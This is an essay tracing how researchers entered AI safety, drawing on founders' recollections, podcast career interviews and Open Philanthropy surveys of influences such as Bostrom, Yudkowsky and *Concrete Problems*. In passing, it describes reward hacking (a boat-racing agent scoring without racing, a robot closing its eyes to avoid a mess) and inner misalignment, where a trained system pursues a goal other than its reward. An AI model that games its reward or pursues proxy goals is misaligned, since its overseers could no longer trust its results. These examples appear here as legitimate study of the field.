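Years later, in a conversation that Anthropic published as *Building Anthropic*, the company's founders discussed how the paper came about. Amodei recalled that he had been putting off another project. Olah called the paper almost a political project. Many researchers didn't take safety seriously at the time, so he and his colleagues collected problems that people would accept as reasonable, often ones already in the literature, and looked for credible co-authors at several institutions. Olah talked to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. He now thinks these weren't really the right problems, but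 he still considers the paper important in building a consensus that the subject was real.

If Olah is right, the paper may have given newcomers more than a list of projects, because a doctoral student with a sceptical supervisor, as Turner had, could now point to authors at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Another founder, the physicist Jared Kaplan, recalled that the "AI winter", when interest and funding dried up, had left AI researchers of that period wary of any ambitious claim. He said people have to believe AI could become very powerful before they will worry about what it might do. Readers of *Concrete Problems* didn't need that belief, because it described accidents that don't require very powerful AI, such as a robot knocking over a vase.

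When OpenAI announced the paper by Amodei and colleagues, it called the problems very practical and said some were already turning up in OpenAI Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, recommended the paper to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the risks were, and said it showed what sorts of research his organisation would be most excited to fund.

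### A reason to care and something to do

These accounts suggest the hypothesis that researchers get a reason to care about AI safety from books and problems to work on from papers. Jacob Steinhardt, who later co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued for the second part in January 2014, when he was a graduate student at Stanford. He was talking to Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the paraphrased record that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt says that showing researchers a well-identified "next core difficulty" is a better way to get them to collaborate than telling them an area matters in the long term. He adds that a good measure of progress would also help, because people tend to work on what they can evaluate.

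Steinhardt doubted that most researchers needed the long-term argument. The orthogonality thesis was one of the first things he saw on MIRI's website. He disagreed with it but still thought the safety of autonomous systems was very important. He would have started with the harm badly engineered systems already do and people's growing reliance on them. He also thought that a researcher who can see the next problem will work on it whether human-level AI is 20 years away or 100.

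Muehlhauser agreed that most researchers would find this approach more compelling. But he had seen at MIRI's workshops that people who treat its problems as interesting mathematics can work all day on questions very close to the important ones and produce nothing useful. The people who had made the most new progress kept asking what an AI would do with the result. If he was right, giving researchers something to do without a reason to care would lead to many papers that did little for safety. The two men were partly talking about different work, since Muehlhauser had logic and decision theory in mind and Steinhardt was thinking of problems whose use is easier to see.

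Turner's story fits the hypothesis well, since *Superintelligence* gave him his reason to work on AI safety and *Concrete Problems* gave him his first project. Jun Shern, who kept online notes on machine-learning papers, also read popular books before the paper. The note on *Concrete Problems* begins by listing books Jun Shern had just finished, including *Superintelligence*, *Human Compatible* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Jun Shern found their long-term case compelling and recommends the paper to readers in the same position because it gives "good concrete places to start". The directions that stood out to Jun Shern included learning from expert demonstrations and estimating how well a model performs on unfamiliar data.

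Jun Shern also had a reason to care about AI safety that didn't come from Bostrom or Russell. In the note, Jun Shern writes that AI systems are already causing messes nobody can understand or predict, and cites Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and the documentary *The Social Dilemma*. Jun Shern's instinct was that a culture of safety around present systems would help with later ones. This is a reading note, not a full account of how someone entered the field, so it shows what the paper was useful for but not whether it changed anyone's career.

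The paper also gives readers a reason to care about safety. Amodei and colleagues argue in their conclusion that small accidents are worth preventing for their own sake and because they could cause a justified loss of trust in automated systems. They find the risk of larger accidents harder to gauge. An engineer who has never thought about extinction can accept that argument, so the division between books that motivate researchers and papers that give them technical problems is not entirely neat.

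### People who already cared and needed a project

Some entrants were motivated and lacked only a way to help. One of Anthropic's founders wanted to work on safety in 2016 but was "not great at math". Some advisers said that helping would take great skill in decision theory, while others didn't expect AI to become very powerful. The founder dithered for about six months, then wrote to people at OpenAI, who replied that engineering work would be useful for safety. According to Anthropic's recording, that reply settled the matter. As the hypothesis predicts, the founder had needed something to do, but the suggestion came from a possible employer rather than a paper.

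Daniel Ziegler told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he came to AI safety through effective altruism (Wiblin and Harris, *PhD or programming?*, 2018). He was finishing a computer science degree, wanted a career that would make a difference, and had become increasingly convinced over several years that AI was going to be a big deal. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose data. Stanford accepted him for a machine-learning PhD even though he had no background in machine learning.

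He went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of catching up to do, and a genetic test had wrongly suggested that he had a heart condition. He also had no research plan of his own that he believed in. He thought he could find projects that "rhymed with AI safety", but none that would make a big difference. So he compared what various safety groups were doing, decided that OpenAI's safety team had the most promising approach, and applied for a job there. He spent about six weeks preparing. With a housemate, he read one or two papers a day from a list of about fifty on reinforcement learning, and rebuilt a handful of the systems they described. He was glad that he could "piggyback on other people's thinking" instead of inventing an agenda.

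He learned how to do the work from those fifty papers, but he doesn't credit any of them with making him want to do it. The OpenAI team did, however, come partly from the same circle as *Concrete Problems*. When Wiblin (2017) asked about the team in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, a year before Ziegler's interview, it consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both co-wrote the paper, and a third person was about to start. Amodei and Christiano, like Russell, may have brought in more people by offering jobs and supervision than by writing.

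### People who were working on AI before they were worried

Catherine Olsson, who appeared in the same episode as Ziegler, described almost the reverse order of events. She was doing a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University, found the work solitary and slow, and wanted to return to software engineering. She expected to end up in a dull data-science job. Then she wrote to Greg Brockman, a fellow MIT student who had co-founded OpenAI, and he told her the company was hiring software engineers.

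She told Wiblin and Harris that deep learning was on the rise and she thought it was a good time to get into it, for the prestige and pay. Many of her friends worried about the long-term effects of AI, so she decided to go somewhere people were discussing them and see for herself. Once at OpenAI, she was struck by how few people anywhere were thinking very seriously about the long term, so she kept the question in mind when making career decisions. Her friends had made her mildly curious, but most of her concern came after she took the job.

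By 2018 she was at Google Brain, working on images that an attacker has altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. She warned listeners who had arrived through effective altruism that the abstractions in a book like *Superintelligence* were "quite far removed from the actual work". She advised them to take the smallest available step towards machine learning, such as a statistics class. She therefore agrees with the half of the hypothesis that says Bostrom's book doesn't give readers a project to work on.

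Asked in Wiblin and Harris's *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (2018) how he had ended up at DeepMind, Jan Leike talked about institutions and people. He had studied mathematics and computer science in Germany, done a PhD in Australia under the theorist Marcus Hutter, and spent six months at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He went to Oxford to concentrate on theory but changed his mind because experimental work on safety was under-explored, seemed easier to him and offered "lots of things to do".

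The supply of problems clearly mattered to Leike, but it affected how he worked on safety more than whether he did. His remarks about hiring suggest that the shortage had changed by 2018. DeepMind's safety team wanted more people with machine-learning PhDs or similar experience but couldn't find enough who were also excited about safety. He insisted that researchers who already had the training didn't need to learn a separate set of skills. If he was right, many of them had safety problems they could work on but lacked a reason to do so. *Concrete Problems* may have been more useful to people like Turner, who had a reason and needed a project, than to the average researcher at a machine-learning conference.

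More recent recruits to Anthropic often resemble Olsson. One founder said in Anthropic's conversation that people frequently join because they are scientifically curious about AI, and that the progress they see then convinces them the technology needs to be safe. These recruits had chosen to work at a company that talks about safety a great deal, so they may have been easier to convince than most.

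### How rarely anyone credits the paper itself

Ethan Perez, one of the eleven researchers in the career interviews of about 2022, gives a technical paper more credit than almost anyone else does. He had competed in mathematics as a teenager and was looking for impactful ways to use his computer science when he came across a suggestion from 80,000 Hours that he could do machine-learning research. He enjoyed his first project and began a PhD, during which he moved towards safety, particularly after reading *AI Safety via Debate*. That 2018 paper, by Amodei, Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, proposes that two AI systems argue for different answers while a person judges. The hope is that false claims will be harder to defend than true ones, so that people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

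Perez already had the skills and a general wish to do good, so the hypothesis predicts that the paper gave him a research topic. It may have, but his published story is only a few sentences long, and the paper could just as well have persuaded him that supervising very capable systems is an important problem. It also isn't strictly an agenda paper, since it proposes and begins to test a single method.

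Few researchers credit *Concrete Problems* (Amodei et al.) with bringing them into AI safety, which is odd for the field's best-known agenda paper. Turner and Jun Shern were both persuaded before they read it. Other readers treat it as an introduction, and Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, still called it an excellent one two years after it was published. Eddy, a computer science undergraduate at the University of Illinois, reviews the paper at length on a blog about getting into safety research. Such a review is evidence that newcomers study the paper, but someone who already has a blog about entering the field didn't need the paper to draw them in.

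Such accounts may be rare partly because of how people describe their work. Olsson complained that "AI safety" is a community of people who like the phrase, doing research that has little in common. Someone who took up distributional shift after reading the section on it in 2016 might call their work robustness research, and nobody would ask how they had entered AI safety. Researchers also usually acknowledge a paper by citing it, whereas a book they read at twenty makes a better story. Both effects would hide some of the paper's influence, though it is hard to say how much.

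The influence of newer agenda papers is even harder to judge. People who entered in 2025 or 2026 had many to choose from and have had little time to write about what influenced them. The recent entrant who began with *AI 2027* followed the order the hypothesis predicts, but with an online scenario in place of the book.

### Amodei's earlier arguments with Yudkowsky

Amodei was already arguing about safety before he worked at Baidu or Google. In 2016, however, he described failures he had seen at the two companies and said that they were roughly where his interest in safety had started. His account makes books and papers sound like separate routes, as this section has treated them so far.

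On 27 October 2013, Amodei, then a biophysics postdoc at Stanford, joined Steinhardt and Karnofsky in meeting Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* opens with Karnofsky saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about MIRI's work. So Amodei knew enough about that work to criticise it regularly some months before *Superintelligence* was published, and the speech recognisers can't have first drawn his attention to the subject. They may have first made it seem real to him, or he may have chosen the part of his history that machine-learning listeners would find most convincing. He wasn't hiding Bostrom and Yudkowsky, since he brought them up himself in the 2016 interview.

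The summary that MIRI (2014) published, which the participants checked, is mostly a list of disagreements. Yudkowsky raised a version of the smile-producing machine that fills the universe with smiling faces instead of making people happy. Amodei and Steinhardt found that class of failure implausible. Less than three years later they were writing about a robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess, a much smaller accident with a similar cause. Amodei also seems to have become more open to the extreme case. He told Wiblin in 2017 that he could see no reason in principle why a very powerful AI couldn't destroy humanity if people handled safety badly enough, though he still rejected the idea that this was the default outcome. He guessed that there was perhaps a better than even chance that the way to make such systems safe would become clear as they got closer, and compared his own work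 to installing a fire alarm.

They also disagreed about recruitment. Amodei and Karnofsky thought it was relatively easy to get people to do something useful about safety, but Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Amodei and Steinhardt believed a plain English description was enough for academics, who are trained to formalise problems once they understand them. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to get a problem 50 or 80 per cent solved before it could hand it to anyone else.

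*Concrete Problems* more or less tested Amodei and Steinhardt's view, since most of it describes problems informally and suggests experiments. Its reception supported their view, and even MIRI called it "a very promising new AI safety research agenda" in its newsletter. However, money, jobs and much more capable systems arrived in the same years, which makes the paper's own effect hard to isolate.

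The paper was therefore influenced a good deal by people whose style it avoids. Its acknowledgements thank Karnofsky and the philosopher Toby Ord as well as leading machine-learning researchers, and four of its six authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. A student can read about the mop and the electrical socket without having heard of Bostrom, but the two routes weren't separate for the people who wrote the paper. If that student later credits the paper, some of the credit belongs to a long argument with Yudkowsky, including the parts that Amodei and Steinhardt thought were wrong.

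Amodei might have written something similar without that argument, given what he had seen at work. But many engineers at Baidu and Google had seen the same systems fail and didn't start working on safety. Conn reminded her listeners that Andrew Ng, who was still at Baidu in 2016, had compared worrying about the long-term dangers of AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

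## Researchers who credit online writing and the communities around it

Justin Shovelain started reading about existential risk in about 2003, eleven years before *Superintelligence* was published. Some of his reading was on SL4, a mailing list where Yudkowsky and others discussed AI and the far future of technology. He chose his university courses by what might help reduce existential risk, and studied computer science, mathematics and physics. He began a PhD, then contacted the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. He joined its fellows programme and stopped doing the PhD. He worked on technical problems at first and later on strategy at Convergence, a research organisation he co-founded.

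Shovelain is one of five people in the eleven career interviews from about 2022 who mention online writing but don't name a book or technical paper. The others are Ramana Kumar, William Saunders, John Wentworth and Ondrej Bajgar. The grouping is loose, because some people outside it also read online. Emmons and Perez mention 80,000 Hours, and Turner had read Yudkowsky's fan fiction before he read Bostrom. At least eight of the eleven interviews include some kind of online reading.

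### From reading to a first job

Kumar began reading LessWrong in about 2008, when it was just starting. Yudkowsky's Sequences introduced him to existential risk and alignment. He was doing a PhD in formal verification and theorem proving, using a computer to prove that a program does what its specification says. While looking for a way to work on alignment, he applied to a MIRI workshop, where he met many people and found collaborators. A project with Benya Fallenstein, who later worked at MIRI, won a grant from the Future of Life Institute. DeepMind was setting up its safety team around this time and already knew of Kumar as a possible recruit. He joined in the second round of hiring.

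Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and effective altruist material while studying computer science. He then did a master's degree that had little to do with safety and spent a year and a half at Google, where he improved his machine learning skills. After that, he attended MIRI's summer fellows programme and interned at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He started a PhD but left before writing a thesis. He then worked at the research organisation Ought on ways for people to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and later joined OpenAI's alignment team.

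Kumar and Saunders both had a reason to care about safety well before they worked on it. The previous section hypothesized that a technical paper gives such researchers a project to work on. But Kumar seems to have got his project from people he met at a workshop, and Saunders started working on safety through a fellowship and an internship.

Wentworth knew about AI safety in college but gave it little attention. During five years as a data scientist, he became deeply interested in what an agent is, at first without thinking about AI. He left his job at a start-up in 2018, the same year MIRI researchers published *Embedded Agency*, a series of online essays about agents that are part of the world they reason about. (Unlike a chess program, which can treat the board as separate from itself, a robot can damage its own computer.) The essays closely resembled some of what Wentworth had been working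 on alone. He went to MIRI's summer fellowship and then got a grant to study abstraction from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is associated with effective altruism. His interest in agency predated the essays, but they showed him that an existing field would want his work.

### Wait But Why and the books behind it

Bajgar was a mathematics student when he read Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* on Wait But Why. It convinced him that AI would be radically important, and he began teaching himself machine learning, but not safety. After graduating he joined IBM Watson, where his work included text understanding, and he attended the large AI conferences. There he gradually became worried that the field was moving fast and nobody was paying attention to the long-term effects. He joined a research scholars programme at Bostrom's institute, and two years later began a PhD in machine learning at Oxford.

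The first part of Urban's essay relies heavily on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who argues that technological progress speeds up because each generation of tools helps people build the next. The second part draws on Bostrom and includes a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting. Turry becomes superintelligent, kills everybody, and keeps producing notes. The story is a version of Bostrom's paperclip machine example, with notes in place of paperclips. Urban also discusses at length Kurzweil's hope that superintelligence will defeat disease and ageing.

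A reader could therefore finish the essay convinced that AI matters enormously and still want to help build it, which is more or less what Bajgar did. In a survey, he might name the blog and leave out Bostrom, who supplied half the argument. But Bostrom doesn't deserve all the credit either, because Bajgar might never have opened a dense book by an Oxford philosopher, and it was the conferences that made him worry. Like Catherine Olsson, he was working in AI before he became seriously concerned.

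A book can also persuade a technically trained reader that alignment matters when online writing has not. Robin Chauhan, a software engineer who hosts the reinforcement-learning podcast TalkRL, had known for some time about a weekly newsletter on alignment research but hadn't appreciated why the subject mattered. He said in 2022 that reading Russell's *Human Compatible* had changed this and was part of the reason he invited the newsletter's editor onto the show. Chauhan didn't become a safety researcher, so his account doesn't describe entry into the field.

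### Rohin Shah's first worries

Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, edited the newsletter. He has worked on safety since 2017, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in December 2025. Shah recalled first worrying that people would find it very hard to oversee superhuman models whose arguments they struggled to follow. He also worried that the models might reason in some alien way, so that people would have to rely on other AI systems to check them. He didn't say where he had come across these arguments.

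*Effective altruism* (2017), a former student's page, records that the University of Washington's effective altruism group had met only once, in November 2014, before Shah and Ethan Bashkansky restarted it in the 2016–17 academic year. Shah then moved from program synthesis to Russell's centre. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, he told Wiblin and Harris (2023) that the centre had been basically the one place where a student could do a PhD on safety. A student who was just as convinced but couldn't get a place there might have stayed in program synthesis.

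Shah has said more about what online writing did for him after he entered the field. He discussed this in the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018), about a year and a half after entering, and said his views had changed a great deal because he "was just so wrong initially". He had first thought the task was to work out people's utility function, a complete ranking of outcomes by how much they value them, and have a machine maximise it. He had come to think this was a bad plan because people's values change with their circumstances and nobody can predict what they will want in a very different future.

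He had also come to expect AI to improve continuously, with small failures before any catastrophic one. He credited this to online posts by Paul Christiano and AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He said he hadn't come across such points when he began because the safety literature that effective altruists commonly read didn't really discuss them. He had become more optimistic that working on present-day problems would help prepare for later ones. One example he gave was a system OpenAI had trained to play a boat-racing game, which found a way to score well without racing properly.

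Shah didn't always agree with the people whose essays he read. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he gave a very roughly 90 per cent chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without further efforts by people focused on the long term. He doubted a view he associated with Yudkowsky's institute, which pictures a powerful AI as an objective with a separate intelligence attached. A trained network, he said, mostly follows rules of thumb that earned reward in the past. He illustrated this with a point from Yudkowsky's own Sequences, that evolution produced creatures that carry out their adaptations without trying to maximise their number of descendants.

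Shah told AI Impacts that for a while he couldn't see any research that felt useful to him for solving alignment, so he had mostly worked on getting AI researchers to think about systems that operate alongside people. He had joined the field's main academic centre two years earlier.

### How much was the reading and how much the people

Shovelain's story is the best evidence for the effect of reading, since his reading shaped his choice of courses before he joined any organisation. But SL4 was a mailing list where readers could argue with the writers, and LessWrong has comments under every essay. Someone who spends years on either has in a sense met the community, even without meeting anyone in person.

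Two of the other career interviews show the opposite order. Vael Gates was a neuroscience PhD student at Berkeley whose interest in computational models of the mind led to Russell's centre. Gates discovered effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI safety through the centre. Dan Hendrycks was in his first year of college when Bastian Stern, later of Open Philanthropy, suggested that he get into AI, which he chose over a career in quantitative trading. He had been highly motivated since reading *The Limits of Morality*, by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in high school, but that book is about the extent of people's moral obligations rather than AI.

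Shah's newsletter allows a more direct comparison of what readers and insiders knew. He told TalkRL that it began when colleagues at the centre were struggling to keep up with new papers and somebody proposed a rota for finding them. He already searched for papers every week, so he offered to email everyone the links. He added a sentence on each paper, then fuller summaries, and eventually made the newsletter public. People anywhere could now follow the field, but Shah told the Future of Life Institute that items tended to appear three to six months after he had heard about them. He had known about *AI Safety via Debate*, the paper that influenced Perez, six or seven months before its publication, and some of what he learned from MIRI might never appear.

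At the end of 2018, one of the problems that troubled Shah most, inner misalignment, had no good public explanation. Training searches for a system that scores well, and it might find one that pursues a goal of its own. If that goal agrees with the reward during training, nobody will notice until conditions change and the two no longer match. Shah knew about the problem from conversations and unpublished drafts, but a newcomer who had read everything on the internet could easily have missed it.

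By 2022 his team at DeepMind was preparing academic work on the same problem. He told TalkRL that this was a sensible division of labour. Researchers can discuss an idea on blogs and forums within days, but outsiders find it hard to tell the good posts from the bad, so somebody has to turn the best ideas into rigorous papers with experiments. A student who credits such a paper is indirectly crediting a conversation that took place years earlier among people who mostly knew one another.

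All five of the online readers in the career interviews went through a programme at MIRI or at Bostrom's institute. These programmes selected people who were already keen, so the interviews may overstate how much the programmes mattered. The most useful person to interview would be someone who read the Sequences, applied for a workshop and was turned down, but the interviews include nobody like that. Surveys with separate questions about reading and personal contacts can help a little.

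### Formal methods, mathematics and machine learning

Kumar and Daniel Ziegler came from formal verification, and Shah from program synthesis. People in these fields know that a proof about a program is only as good as the specification. A program can meet its specification and still not do what its designers wanted, much as King Midas got what he asked for and regretted it. Knowing this may have made the online arguments easier for the three to accept, though that is a guess based on only three people. Despite this background, Shah told AI Impacts that proving an AI system aligned seemed to him basically impossible.

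Machine-learning researchers are trained differently, and Shah told Wiblin and Harris that the machine-learning field is "fairly allergic to conceptual arguments". Theories of how neural networks work have often failed to predict experimental results, so researchers want to see experiments. Shah largely agrees with them, and said that much of the conceptual work on the Alignment Forum, a site closely tied to LessWrong, doesn't persuade him much because he expects there are counterarguments he hasn't thought of.

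He made an exception for the argument that a correct reward function doesn't guarantee a system that pursues the reward. For example, a game-playing agent might get a point for reaching a coin that, in training, always lies at the right-hand end of the level. A reward for reaching the right-hand end would give identical scores. The training procedure uses only the scores to adjust the network, so it would produce the same network with either reward. Nobody can tell from the reward function alone whether the agent will go for the coin or the right-hand end when the coin is somewhere else. Shah thinks many machine-learning researchers would hear this argument and still ask for empirical results.

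None of the six people in this section was an established machine-learning experimentalist when they first read the online writing. Saunders and Bajgar later became machine-learning engineers, but they read the essays as students. This hardly distinguishes them from the people who credit *Superintelligence*, who were also students when they read it. One of those people, Emmons, studied computer science, as Saunders did. Perez, who credits a technical paper, was already doing a PhD when he read it. Irpan comes closest to an experimentalist who read the online writing early, but he didn't move to safety until years later.

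## Surveys that count what influenced people already in the field

Eleven career interviews can show that reading influenced some people, but they are too few to show how much it mattered compared with friends, courses and jobs. Open Philanthropy had already asked a much larger group about this. Between September and November 2020, it invited 242 people to take a survey, and 217 did. Each received $200 for what was probably about three hours of work. Staff found the invitees through advisers in fields such as technical AI safety, biosecurity and community-building. They asked each adviser to recommend anyone the adviser would rather keep in the field than have $150,000 donated to the adviser's second-favourite organisation.

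Most respondents to the *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) did work meant to benefit the long-term future, or were interested in doing it. This work included AI safety, pandemic prevention and running effective altruism groups. Of the respondents, 68 per cent had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 39 per cent held a doctorate or were working towards one. The published results pool people in technical AI work with those in many other categories, so they don't show whether a book that scored well was liked by machine-learning researchers or by biosecurity students.

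### Four measures of influence

Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grant-making in this area. They asked respondents what had most increased their expected positive impact on the world, which is a little different from asking what brought them into a field. The wording probably favoured organisations, because an employer can help someone for years, while a book can bring them into a field only once.

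Two of the measures came from open questions. Respondents listed anything that had helped them since they became teenagers, then picked the four most important items. Open Philanthropy counted how many respondents put each item in their top four and how many mentioned it at all. Respondents could name anything, so they might choose a supportive family or medical school over a book.

The other two measures used a list of 34 organisations, works and meeting places, such as forums and local groups. Respondents rated how far each one had helped or hindered them. "Slightly helped" was worth 1 point, "helped" 3 and "helped a lot" 10, with matching negative scores for hindrance. Someone who ticked both "slightly hindered" and "helped" contributed the average, (−1 + 3)/2 = 1. An item's score was its share of all respondents' points. Respondents also named the three items that had helped them most,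 and Rose counted those answers separately.

The results depended a good deal on how the question was asked. Open Philanthropy, which was paying the respondents and knew who they were, came first or second when they saw its name on the list, and 13th or 15th when they had to think of it themselves. About a fifth of the 50 respondents Rose looked at closely put one organisation, work or meeting place in their top four, then passed it over for a different one when choosing from the list. Rose advised giving the four measures about equal weight.

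### Books and blogs next to people and organisations

Respondents gave organisations 60 to 70 per cent of the credit they assigned to listed items, works such as books and blogs 20 to 30 per cent, and meeting places 10 to 20 per cent. These shares depend partly on how many items of each kind Open Philanthropy listed.

Works do worse when the comparison includes named individuals whom respondents had dealt with directly rather than read, which only the top-four measure allows. On that measure, organisations got roughly 40 per cent of the credit, individuals 30, works 15 and groups 10. The 15 per cent overstates works' share of all answers, because these percentages cover only the 38 per cent of top-four answers that named a particular organisation, work, meeting place or person. The rest were things like "EA community" or an open-minded temperament. Particular works therefore made up about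 6 per cent of all top-four answers (15 per cent of 38 per cent), or about 50 out of 867.

A few authors still did very well. Rose picked out seven influences that scored highly on several measures, and three of them were the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. The others were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, and local and university effective altruism groups. One person's writing had therefore influenced these respondents about as much as some organisations had. But Open Philanthropy grouped works by author, so Bostrom's score covers his papers as well as *Superintelligence*, and nobody can tell how much of it is due to the book.

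Respondents also described how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, including rationality and Bostrom's writing on existential risk. Their median age at the time was 20. Open Philanthropy reported that a friend, partner, relative or other personal contact played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36 per cent). In about a quarter of cases, that person was central. No single individual introduced more than two respondents.

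Bostrom's works were much less successful as an introduction. Rose was surprised that more respondents first met the ideas in a class at school or university (about 4 per cent, nearly always in a philosophy class) than through Bostrom. Yet his works were among the strongest influences overall. The most likely explanation for this gap is that most people who valued his writing already knew something of effective altruism or the rationalist community when they read it. Casper and Emmons fit this pattern. His high score is therefore weak evidence of how a machine-learning researcher without that background would respond to *Superintelligence*.

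Some people encountered Bostrom's ideas indirectly. Tim Urban's blog, Wait But Why, wasn't on Open Philanthropy's list, but several respondents named it as their introduction, either through an essay on superintelligence that draws on Bostrom or through one on careers that links to 80,000 Hours.

### The missing agenda papers

Open Philanthropy's published account names no technical agenda papers, but it includes only the top ten items for each measure, partly to avoid embarrassing the low scorers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* may have been on the list that respondents rated, though Rose didn't single it out as a strong influence. If it wasn't on the list, respondents couldn't rate it beside Bostrom's works, and the two measures that used the list can't compare the books with the papers.

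The open questions are more useful here because any respondent could have written the paper in. Rose read every answer, looking for influences that many respondents shared but the list had missed. The closest match was Wait But Why, which was important to only a few people. So it is unlikely that many respondents credited an agenda paper that Open Philanthropy had forgotten to list.

Respondents could still have credited a paper's influence to something else. OpenAI scored near the top on some measures because it employed some of the respondents. A student who read *Concrete Problems* and then got a job on the safety team that Amodei and Christiano had set up there might reasonably name OpenAI as what had helped most. Open Philanthropy weighted each respondent by its advisers' guess at how much good their career would do, and OpenAI scored much higher on the weighted figures because its employees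 tended to have high weights and to credit their employer.

A slightly later and broader survey hints at what academics might want from such a paper. In early 2021, AI Safety Support, an organisation that helped people enter the field, asked respondents what would help them work on AI safety. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, academics were much more interested than people in industry in reading lists, overviews and ideas for projects, while people in industry wanted jobs, internships and fellowships. An agenda paper supplies most of what the academics wanted. However, only 31 academics answered the question, and they were already interested enough in AI safety to fill in a survey about it.

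### More complaints about rationalist sources

Rose classed 10 of the 34 items as rationalist or close to it. To compare how respondents felt about the items, Rose dropped the neutral answers and calculated what share of the rest was positive. Many of the 34 scored 100 per cent. The rationalist items tended to score lower, and respondents more often said these had hindered them, although such reports were rare for nearly every item.

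The pattern had exceptions. Some rationalist organisations and writings scored highly, and the lowest score, 17 per cent, went to an item outside the group. Some sources that drew complaints had also helped respondents a great deal on balance. Yudkowsky's works were among the strongest influences in the survey, so a source can put some people off and still be one of the most effective at keeping others.

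These complaints came from people who had stayed in the field. Rose warned that the survey was mostly about success stories and would miss anyone whom the ideas or the community had wholly repelled. For example, an experimentalist who read three of Yudkowsky's essays, disliked the tone and went back to computer vision would not have been invited to take part. The true amount of irritation could be much larger than the survey suggests, or fairly small if most people who disliked the essays would never have worked on safety anyway.

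Rose estimates that most of the influences respondents described dated from 2015 to 2018. *Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, so the survey could hardly have picked up much of its effect.

### The survey of 2023

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) ran a similar survey in 2023. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a 2026 post by one of its grant-makers, reports how many of the 329 respondents put each influence in their top four without seeing a list. University groups came first with 82 people, or 25 per cent, followed by 80,000 Hours with 66. Yudkowsky's writing had 37, about 11 per cent. Bostrom's had 12, or 4 per cent, the same as Toby Ord's. The table includes influences named by as few as five people, but no technical paper.

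Respondents in 2023 also chose their top four from a list of named items. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, published some of those results in a fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. Lightcone had an interest in looking influential, but the figures, rounded to the nearest five, came from Open Philanthropy.

| Influence | People who named it unprompted | People who chose it from a list |
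|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 90 |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 125 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 70 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 45 |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 60 |
| LessWrong, apart from Yudkowsky | 12 | 40 |

Showing respondents a list made little difference to how many named Yudkowsky, but it more than tripled the number who named LessWrong. People seem to recall an author they admired more easily than a website where they read many authors. A technical paper with six authors might be more like the website. If so, unprompted questions would undercount papers, but neither set of published figures includes a paper, so they can't be used to check this.

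Bostrom's 4 per cent is far below the three in eleven who credited *Superintelligence* in the career interviews. If 4 per cent were the true rate among safety researchers, a random sample of eleven would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including three or more such people. Differences between the two groups probably account for much of the gap. Many of the survey's respondents weren't safety researchers, and they were mostly describing influences from 2020 to 2022, when newcomers had more books to choose from. They also could list only four influences each.

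That last point matters because a book can first interest someone in the field and still not be among their top four influences. The 2026 post includes several short accounts of how people entered the field. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organisation Apollo Research, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week of university, but when asked what had mattered most, he talked about people he looked up to, research grants and the MATS training programme. Gabriel Wu of OpenAI received Ord's book on existential risk as a new student at Harvard, but gave much of the credit to older students who had reminded him to apply for things.

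Reading as a whole doesn't seem to have become less influential between the two surveys. Authors and blogs received 106 mentions in the 2023 table. If every respondent filled all four places, that is about 8 per cent of all mentions, close to the 6 per cent that works received in 2020. The two surveys sorted answers differently, so the comparison is only rough.

### Courses, podcasts, videos and the news

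By 2023 newcomers could take courses and short training programmes that had barely existed when Turner and Casper started out, but few respondents put any of these in their top four. Six named MATS, five the online version of the AGI Safety Fundamentals course, and seven the training camps run by the research organisation Redwood. But university groups also ran reading groups based on such courses. Adam Kaufman, now at Redwood, joined one at Harvard and remembers the group and its members as the important thing. The 82 people who named a university group may therefore have included many who took a course and read its papers.

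In the 2020 EA Survey, run by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, roughly 7 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast, against about 2 per cent in Open Philanthropy's survey. The EA Survey was open to anyone and had about ten times as many respondents. Among those who got involved before 2017, only 3 per cent had first heard of effective altruism on a podcast. The rise came mostly from Sam Harris's programme, which about 60 per cent of the people who chose "podcast" said they had heard. However, these people were discovering effective altruism, and only some of them will have become involved with AI.

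Someone who had worked on AI Safety Support's 2021 survey estimated, from when the answers arrived, that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. A popular presenter can send many viewers to a form in one afternoon, so the estimate suggests that many people who wanted to help with safety watched Miles, but not that his videos had persuaded them. No video channel appears in the 2023 table, where respondents were further along in their careers. The organisers of another survey asked 70 people more or less directly what had convinced them to worry about AI risk, but offered the results only privately.

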